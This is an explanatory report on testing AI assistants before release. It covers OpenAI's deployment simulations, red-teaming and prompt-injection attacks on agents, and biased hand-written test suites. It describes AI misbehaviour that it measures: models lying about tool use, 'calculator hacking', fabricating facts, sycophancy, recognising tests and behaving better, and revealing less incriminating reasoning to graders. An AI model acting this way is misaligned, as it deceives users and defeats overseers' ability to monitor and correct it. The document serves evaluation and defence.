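
### Predicting the rate itself

The forecast rates were usually close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if a behaviour's true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This is less impressive than it looks. Some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so last month's rates would also correlate strongly with the actual ones.

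The simulation therefore needed to beat a simple forecast that nothing would change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues had preregistered this comparison, which means that they publicly filed the method of scoring before they saw the outcomes. For a forecast rate *p*, and *K* incidents in *N* real responses, the score is

loss = −(1/*N*) [*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)].

The loss is low when the forecast assigns a high probability to the observed count. The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The one-sided *p*-value of 0.66 gives no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

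A few categories show how this happened. The rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

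Lying about tools rose threefold, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, when they rose, and this error cancelled the accuracy gained on lying about tools. Most of the remaining shortfall in accuracy came from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this as a search. The forecast for that behaviour was 21 times too low.

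The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. This split favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on the behaviours that changed most, and nobody can pick those out before release. Even so, a team relying on a no-change forecast would never be warned of a new problem, such as the tripling in lying about tools.

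The simulation also beat rate forecasts that Williams and colleagues derived from the difficult prompts, in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). This is weaker evidence than such a *p*-value usually provides. They filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and those gave a *p*-value of 0.13. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected an error in the forecasts derived from the difficult prompts, and the correction raised the *p*-value from 0.006 to 0.047. Because they had already seen the outcomes by then, they do not treat the final result as confirmatory.

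### An unfaithful replay or changed inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product, or because people send the new model different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated the two with an extra replay after the release. Write *r*(5.4) for the rate in GPT-5.4's real traffic, and *r*(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast. The extra replay, *r*(5.4→5.4), has GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations. Then

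*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)].

In the first bracket, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the replay environment. In the second, the model and the environment are the same, so any difference comes from the prefixes.

Suppose the support team forecasts 5 invented promises per 1,000 replies, but the live rate is 12. The team replays the new conversations and gets 6. The environment has halved the rate (6/12) and the older prefixes have lowered it by a further sixth (5/6), so the team should work on the environment first.

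OpenAI's largest errors arose because the replays didn't fully match the live product. With a perfect match, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault, which they have since fixed, was generating the replayed responses with different software from the live product's. Tools add to the problem, since a web search may return different pages during the replay than it did originally. OpenAI considers it good news that the errors came from the replays, because engineers can make a replay more faithful but can't stop users from changing what they ask.

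The prefixes had a small effect partly because each model replaced a close relative in the same product within a few months, so the conversations had little time to change. The prefixes also contained the old model's answers, which can distort how a new model performs, as *Hy-MultiTurn* showed in its tests of fixed histories. For these 20 behaviours, the combined effect of changing conversations and old answers was modest.

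More recent prefixes might reduce this part of the error further. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's prompt may have caused some of that variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and now think that sampling from the latest weeks might have been better.

A team can measure the fidelity of its environment before any release by replaying the current system on its own conversations. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 38 per 100,000, but its real rate was 56. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 37, almost the same as for GPT-5.2. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual 63 than the published forecast of 37. But this correction isn't reliable. For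 sexual content, it gives 81, which is further from the actual 110 than the uncorrected forecast of 92.

### Misbehaviour that nobody had listed

The third step, the audit, could matter more than the rates because it might find faults for which no test exists. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that release, it found the behaviour, even though the older model's answers in the prefixes didn't contain it. They know of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period. (Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against what the user or developer wanted, such as deception.)

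An audit of real traffic after GPT-5.4's release found no new behaviours. With about 700,000 conversations, a new behaviour with a rate of 3 per 100,000 would have produced about 20 examples. The audit should therefore rule out new behaviours above roughly that rate, assuming it notices every behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is calculator hacking, which was unusually common in GPT-5.1.

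### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it does in real use. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a record came from real use or a test, and they had monitors search the model's written reasoning for two kinds of remark.

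| | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The model recognised the conventional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it mistook for tests often came from people asking for help with schoolwork or trying out what ChatGPT could do.

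The conventional tests in this comparison were coding benchmarks, a mathematics competition, difficult questions and artificial scenarios that tempt a model to cheat or deceive. They did not include the Challenging Prompts, and OpenAI notes that many of its own evaluations come from real traffic and don't have this problem. A fixed suite can be just as realistic if it uses real conversations. The support team's 160 past failures and 120 random conversations should look as natural to a model as a fresh sample, but some of its 120 staff-written cases may not.

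GPT-5.2 was also answering prefixes from its own conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would notice that a different model had written the earlier answers. Later models may also be more alert to signs that they are being tested. According to the publication Transformer, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was much more likely than its predecessor to mention in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

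### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls and a recording has no response to a call that the old system never made. An unreleased model with live tools could leak data or damage files during the test. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' responses.

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, using only tasks for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.5 did the work and GPT-5.4 played the tools. To make its responses realistic, GPT-5.4 had four aids:

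- the original record of the task, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely;
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

Another copy of GPT-5.4 judged how realistic the simulations were. It was given the same prefix with a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, where chance would be 50%. Each aid also helped on its own.

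When one version of GPT-5.4 judges another's simulations, it may overlook the simulator's errors, so a different judge might do better. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools. OpenAI reports that the rates of misbehaviour were "just about" within the margin of error of those with real tools.

OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside customers, so the result is better evidence of risk inside the company than outside it.

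If a candidate version of a support assistant looks up an order that the baseline never opened, the simulator could use past lookups to return a plausible order. But if the right refund depends on what that order really contained, the team needs a sandbox with the true records.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to older ChatGPT models if they agreed to share their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each generated a new final response for 100,000 of these conversations.

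Forecasts from the public data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The public data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models. They describe the forecasts as surprisingly accurate, but the range containing 95% of them included errors as large as about 11-fold. Errors were much larger for the categories most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. Still, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate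 seen in real use.

Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the prompts. Eleven of those models also appear in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for dangerous behaviour, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Although Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious failures, Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly measure ordinary faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse.

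A company with no logs of its own could start from a collection like WildChat, but WildChat contains general chat from years ago, so the shop would learn very little from it about refunds.

### What a sample of recent traffic leaves out

Replaying a sample of recent traffic misses most rare failures. OpenAI could detect failures in its experiments down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where failures are likely and then correcting the estimates for this, but they have not yet tried it.

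Replaying more traffic does not help forecast how a model will behave with new features, because old traffic contains no requests that use them. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that staff using a model trained for very long tasks had encountered failures that the existing pre-release evaluations missed. The company paused access and built new tests. Replaying short conversations with an older model would probably not reveal such failures.

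Privacy rules also narrow the sample. If the shop is allowed to replay only the conversations of customers who consented, and has to drop any with photographs, it will miss most complaints about damaged goods, and the forecast will describe only the remaining customers.

The forecast also depends on the graders, and step five can't reveal their errors. If a grader wrongly flags 10 responses in every 100,000, a behaviour with a true rate of 10 will be measured at 20 both before and after release. The forecast would then match the rate measured after release but be twice the true rate. Many of the graders for dishonesty also rely on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. Part of the 53% fall in serious flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour becoming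 harder to detect.

Each replay stops after one response, and the old assistant wrote all the earlier replies. If a candidate concedes a little more each time a customer complains, the simulation won't show how far the concessions go. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, though a long argument about a refund may depend more on earlier replies than the average chat does.

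### A random sample beside a fixed suite

The support team could run both its 400-case suite and a fresh random sample of 2,000 recent messages before each release.

| | Fixed suite of 400 cases | Random sample of 2,000 recent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Direct between versions, even a year apart | Direct only between versions that answer the same sample |
| Coverage | Situations that someone chose to keep | Whatever customers now ask, in proportion |
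| Cost | Labels last for many runs | New judgements each time, plus work on privacy and the replay environment |
| One known bug | Tested on every run | Often absent from the sample |

Suppose one conversation in 2,000 is about a refund on a gift card. The random sample will contain one on average, and more than a third of samples will contain none. The suite holds the exact conversation in which the assistant once made the forbidden promise, and the team can run it ten times before every release. The random sample would need about 20,000 messages to include ten gift-card conversations.

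Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant invent a delivery date in 1% of its replies. About 20 of the 2,000 sampled replies would contain an invented date, enough for someone reviewing or auditing them to notice the pattern. The assistant might invent dates in four of its replies to the suite's test cases, and all four might pass because nobody had written a check for delivery dates. The team can also use the sample to estimate how many customers would be affected, which they can't do with a suite made largely of past failures.

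A person would need 167 hours to judge 2,000 replies at five minutes each, so replaying traffic is practical only with an automated grader. People would then check the replies it flagged and a sample of those it passed. Once the software exists, enlarging the sample mostly takes more computing time, whereas someone has to write each new test case by hand.

The random sample is weakest for comparisons over time, because its results also change when customers' requests do. The team can run the old version on the new sample, but the provider of a rented model may have retired that version. If so, only a fixed suite with stored replies allows a comparison.

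OpenAI uses both kinds of test. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists Deployment Simulation alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. When the support team's random sample includes an invented delivery date, the team should add that conversation to the fixed suite, because the next sample may not include a customer who asks the same thing.

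## What fixed cases show about users who attack the system

The fixed suite and the sample of recent traffic both give the support team an average over many inputs. That average is a fair measure of how well the assistant serves customers who want help with an order, but not of how well it resists someone who wants a refund on a kettle they intend to keep, because that person can try many inputs, find one that works and send it again.

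### The average and the worst case

If *P*(*x*) is again the share of traffic made up of input *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the assistant fails on it, ordinary customers meet a failure rate of

Σₓ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

but an attacker who has found the assistant's weakest point gets

maxₓ *f*(*x*).

The second formula doesn't contain *P*(*x*), so an input can be too rare to affect the average and still decide the worst case.

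Suppose one customer message in 100,000 has a wording that always makes the assistant pay an undeserved €60 refund. With 100,000 conversations a month, ordinary customers trigger this about once a month, and the shop loses €60. Then someone discovers the wording and uses it 500 times a month, costing the shop another €30,000. The failure rate across all traffic rises from 0.001% to about 0.5%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

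The suite would almost certainly have missed this wording, since even 400 random customer messages would have a 99.6% chance of not containing it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts the chance of a clean result at the same failure rate at 99.5% with 520 prompts and 36.8% with 100,000. By the rule of three, the team would need about 300,000 random cases without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. That limit would apply only to ordinary messages, because attackers don't choose theirs at random.

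An attack also doesn't have to work every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. If an attack works 1% of the time, ten runs of a test case would have a 90% chance of missing it. One study examined in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) allowed 392 attempts, which would give the same attack a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports tests of an agent that used a Claude model from 2024. The average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

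A test run with no failures is still good evidence about common failures, but weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur compares two possibilities, that a system fails at a given rate or at half that rate. If the given rate is 1%, 520 independent prompts without a failure multiply the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If the given rate is 1 in 100,000, the same result raises those odds by only 0.3%, whereas a single failure would double the odds of the higher rate.

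If the assistant withstands every attack in the suite, the team knows that those attacks failed in the attempts it made. To conclude anything about other attacks, the team has to assume that they resemble the stored ones. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The attack prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

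### Why known attacks belong in the suite

An update can make an old attack work again, even when it makes the system harder to attack overall. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, studied this in image classifiers, which an attacker can mislead by altering an image very slightly. They call an image a robustness negative flip if the old model withstood every alteration they tried and the new model fails on at least one. For *N* images, the rate is

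RNF = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**(no attack found on image *i* for the old model, and at least one found for the new).

Angioni and colleagues searched for attacks on each of seven models, using the same 2,000 test images. When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, about 2% to 6% of the images went from resisting attack to being vulnerable. In one update, the share of vulnerable images fell from 41.6% to 40.7%, but 6.3% of the images were newly vulnerable. Some of these may have been vulnerable before the update, since a search can miss an attack.

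Efforts to prevent ordinary regressions can make this problem much worse. Angioni and colleagues tested a method from Yan and colleagues that trains a new model to imitate the old one. In one update, the method reduced ordinary negative flips from 3.3% to 1.1% of images but raised robustness negative flips from 5.3% to 40.4%. A test suite without attack cases would have shown only the improvement.

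Updating a malware detector can make it miss malware it used to catch. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) tested several common methods of updating Android malware detectors. With some of them, 3% to 6% of the malware was caught before an update but missed after it, though average performance on past data stayed high. Old samples still matter because malware authors reuse them or change them slightly. *MADAR* (2025) describes how attackers could bring back old malware once a detector retrained only on new samples no longer detects it.

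Stone (2022), of Google's security research team Project Zero, documented a real example from ordinary software. Developers fixed a flaw in the Safari browser in 2013 but reintroduced it in 2016, and in 2022 attackers were found to be exploiting it. A stored test of the original flaw might have caught the mistake in 2016.

The support team should therefore keep every successful attack as a must-pass case and run it more often than an ordinary one. These cases will reveal only some robustness negative flips, because the candidate may fail on an input that nobody tried on the baseline. Angioni and colleagues could count such flips because they repeated the search for attacks on each model.

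### How a list of known attacks misleads

A fix can stop the attack saved as a test case without removing the weakness behind it. Stone reviewed 18 software flaws that attackers were found to have exploited in the first half of 2022, before a fix was available. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. In two of them, the earlier patch had blocked only the route used in the demonstration attack, and attackers reached the same flaw by another route. Stone concluded that more thorough patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18.

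The support team could make the same mistake by adding a prompt line that refuses the exact request a fraudster used. The stored case would then pass on every run, even though a reworded request might still get the refund. To check the fix, someone other than its author should write new versions of the request and keep them hidden until the fix is finished.

Publishing the test cases adds to the problem because attackers can see which attempts the developers already check for and concentrate on others. Keeping the cases private offers only limited protection, since anyone who can use the live assistant can test which requests it refuses.

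Opponents also respond to each release. A malware author who finds that a detector catches an app has a reason to alter that app, whereas the changes in customers' requests discussed earlier mostly have nothing to do with the assistant's weaknesses. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, and tested them on later apps without retraining. The table shows the results for one of the best detectors.

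| Apps tested | Malware missed | Harmless apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014, kept out of training | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

If a team had used the 2013–2014 test apps as its fixed suite, the unchanged detector would have caught 98.3% of the suite's malware every year, but it would have missed more than half of the malware in live use. Haque and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to malware writers adapting. Changes to Android and to ordinary programming practice also contributed, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The miss rate also varied widely from year to year.

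Other work on Android malware also finds that old test results overstate how well detectors work. Using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) found that the performance of well-known detectors could drop by up to 50% when the test apps were all newer than the training apps and included a realistic share of malware. *Moirae* (2026) reports that one detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% accuracy on 2017 apps to 61.5% on 2021 apps.

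*Moirae* also presents a newer system, which observes how an app behaves when it runs and needs no training on old samples. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on the same five years of apps. This is encouraging, but the people who wrote that malware could not have adapted to a system that didn't exist yet.

In 2025 and 2026, comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks on language models found that models that resisted known attacks often failed against new ones designed to target them. CAISI, for example, measured a success rate of 11% for the strongest known attack and 81% for the strongest new one.

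### Ways to find new attacks

The support team can add four kinds of work to its list of known attacks.

| Addition | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing red teaming | Skilled people adapt to the current version | Results depend on who attacks and for how long |
| Bounties and competitions | Many outsiders bring different ideas | The amount of effort varies between versions |
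| Automated search | Can run on every candidate with the same budget | Finds only the kinds of weakness it can search for |
| Families of cases from incidents | Tests whether a fix covers more than one wording | Stays close to attacks that have already happened |

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 outside participants made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Every model was successfully attacked at least once, but attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others.

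Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was much less common. The stored attacks in a regression suite come from older and often weaker versions, so an improved candidate may withstand all of them and still have weaknesses of its own.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red-teaming system for the agent in the company's Atlas browser, which can act on web pages for the user. The system is trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses that would let an attacker take control of the agent, so that engineers can fix them before anyone exploits them. The company doesn't expect to finish this work, and Fortune (2025) quotes it as writing that prompt injection attacks are "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

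Because some attacks will probably remain, the support team should also limit the damage a successful attack can do. If the payment tool allowed only three refunds per account each month, the person who made 500 false claims would need 167 accounts to get them all refunded in one month.

A red team's failure to break a system is informative only if the red team would probably have broken an unsafe system and failed to break an acceptable one. Kaur gives an example with invented numbers, in which a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the system is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. If it would break an acceptable system 85% of the time, those odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. The team can estimate how often its red team would break an unsafe system by asking it to attack an old version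 with a known weakness, without saying what the weakness is.

When a new attack succeeds, the team can vary its wording, language and product to create a family of cases. Stone recommends a similar search for related flaws after every incident, and reports that most researchers who try it find more than one. Like the variants of a template, the cases in a family should count as one test in the total score. Even if results within each family have a correlation of only 0.1, a figure Kaur uses as an example, 100 cases made up of 25 variants of each of four attacks provide about as much information as 29 unrelated cases.

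### Whether the results can be compared

One objection to searching for attacks is that the results are hard to compare between versions. Chouldechova and colleagues show how easily such comparisons go wrong, using a published study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. But its own method counted as successful if any of 392 replies complied, while the rival got only one reply.

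The support team could mislead itself in the same way. Suppose its red team reaches 5 of 50 goals against the baseline with one attempt at each, and 12 of 50 against the candidate with ten attempts at each. The candidate looks worse because the red team reached 24% of the goals instead of 10%. But if all the goals were equally hard, 24% in ten attempts would mean only about 2.7% per attempt, compared with 10% for the baseline, so the candidate would be much harder to attack.

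Graders can also distort the comparison. If the true success rate is *α*, the expected measured rate is

(share of successes the grader recognises) × *α* + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − *α*).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. But the grader makes different kinds of error on each, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. If a candidate words its refusals in a new way, the grader's errors could change and make it seem less safe, even if attacks succeed no more often.

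People may also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten test requests that were supposed to break a provider's rules on political activity, and judged that only one would clearly break them. The support team should decide in advance whether, for example, using a false story to get a €5 goodwill voucher counts.

The objection applies to success rates, which much red teaming isn't meant to measure. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however many attempts it took. For a fair comparison of two versions, the same people should attack both in the same week, with the same goals and number of attempts, and someone should check a sample of the grader's verdicts on each.

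Even then, small differences will be hard to detect. Each attempt in a campaign builds on the last, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If four of five campaigns succeed against the baseline and two of five against the candidate, the difference could easily be luck. A fixed list of unrelated prompts gives more trials, but Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would take about 3,700 prompts for each version if each is tested on a separate set. Testing both versions on the same prompts and pairing the results would reduce that number, but the support team's list of known attacks would still be far too short.

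## Cases written by the people who built the system

Apart from red teams, which try to make the assistant fail, the people who write test cases have usually spent months making it work. At a small company, one person may write both the prompt and the test cases. Cases written by the people who built the assistant can pass even when it serves customers badly.

### Five ways the cases mislead

Suppose the person who wrote the prompt believes the thirty-day returns window starts when the shop sends an order, although under the policy it starts on delivery. The prompt tells the assistant to count from dispatch, and the same person writes a case that expects a refusal on day 31 after dispatch. The assistant refuses a customer whose parcel arrived 25 days ago, and the case passes. More cases by the same person wouldn't help, because they would contain the same mistake.

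Authors who understand the policy still tend to test what they expect to work. Someone who has just added exchanges to the system might write ten cases in which a customer swaps a white kettle for a black one, and none in which the black one is out of stock.

Expected answers also reflect the designers' view of a good reply. If the team values brevity, a test case about a lost parcel might require an apology and a refund in two sentences. A new version of the system that first asks whether the customer would prefer a replacement would fail, even if most customers would welcome the question.

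Test messages written by a system's designers are usually tidier than real ones. A designer might write, "I would like to return the kettle from my last order," while a customer writes, "hi its me again about the kettle, my wife sent the photo tues, still nothing??" An assistant can handle the first message correctly and fail to understand the second. A model may also recognise a test message by its format, as GPT-5.2 did, and behave differently.

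A team that controls the release gate can also delete cases that its candidate fails. Suppose the support team decides that the ten refund cases its candidate broke were ambiguous, and deletes them. On the remaining 70 refund cases, the baseline passes 62 (88.6%) and the candidate passes 64 (91.4%), so the deletion turns a ten-point loss into a gain of about three points. Some of the ten may really be ambiguous, but the team looked for ambiguity only where the candidate had done badly, and would probably have found some among the other 70 too.

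### Experiments on how testers choose their tests

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (1994) describes a version of it among testers, who tend to pick data that should make a program work, although data meant to break it might reveal more. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, reports the same pattern and links it to more defects in released software.

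*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combined an original experiment with three replications. It compared how many tests people designed for behaviour stated in the specification with how many they designed for situations it left out. For the support assistant, a test of a return on day ten would belong to the first group, and a test of returning one item from a two-item bundle, which the policy doesn't mention, would belong to the second. Participants clearly favoured tests of stated behaviour, and in the combined results time pressure made the imbalance worse.

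This finding should carry over well to the written cases in a regression suite, because the people who write them do much the same job, often shortly before a release. The harm may be smaller, though. A regression suite is supposed to confirm that stated behaviour still works, so it can reasonably contain a large share of confirming cases. That share becomes a problem if the team treats a high pass rate as evidence about situations nobody wrote down. The experiments also measured which tests people designed, which is only indirect evidence of how many bugs they would miss.

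### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

An obvious remedy is to have someone else write the cases. The assumption is that people who work separately make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They were studying a way to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority's answer.

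In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

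The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they often failed together. If program *i* fails on a share *p*ᵢ of the inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

1 − Πᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ).

The first product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of joint failures. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

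About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result at a computer's limited precision. A first analysis found that every common fault involved programs from both universities, so similar training at one university doesn't explain the overlap. Overconfidence doesn't explain it either, since most of the 21 students who estimated their program's reliability guessed too low.

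The cause remains uncertain. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect the specification, the one thing all the programmers shared, but no known published study has tested this. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was an unlikely cause because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

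In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected by chance. Most of these failures probably came from one geometry mistake, in which programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

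Writing the expected answer to a test case is like writing a small second version of the program. The author works out what the policy requires, and the case reveals a fault only if the assistant's answer differs. Knight and Leveson discuss a similar method, in which testers run two versions of a program and assume the output is correct wherever the versions agree. Their result shows that such agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

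The tenfold figure can't be applied directly to the support assistant. A returns policy involves less geometry than missile defence and leaves more room for interpretation, so shared mistakes could be rarer or more common. Knight and Leveson also studied short programs for only one problem, and warned that other problems might give different results. But their students worked separately, while the support assistant's designers and testers attend the same meetings, which should make shared mistakes more likely.

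### Tests that a model writes for its own work

The problem is easier to measure when a language model writes both the program and the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had models write tests for faulty programs that five models had produced for standard programming tasks. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently of the code. The study left out faults that were easy to detect, so both rates would be higher on ordinary code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

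A test can also pass on faulty code and fail once the fault is fixed. For *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) inserted faults into 145 past changes to three open-source projects and had a model write regression tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that had passed only on the faulty code still did so. The study assumed that developers keep every generated test without reading it, so a team that reviews the tests should do better.

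The support team would run the same risk if it saved the baseline's replies as expected answers. If the baseline wrongly refused refunds on sale items, a candidate that correctly granted them would fail those cases, and the harness would report the fix as a set of negative flips.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no test for it when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The update was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI says one change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

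The stored evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality looked good before the release. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, which mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model. But this research was not yet part of the release process, and the company had not chosen to measure sycophancy before a release.

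OpenAI also overruled expert testers who were uneasy about the update. They had not named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, and released it because users in the A/B test had liked it. It now calls this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

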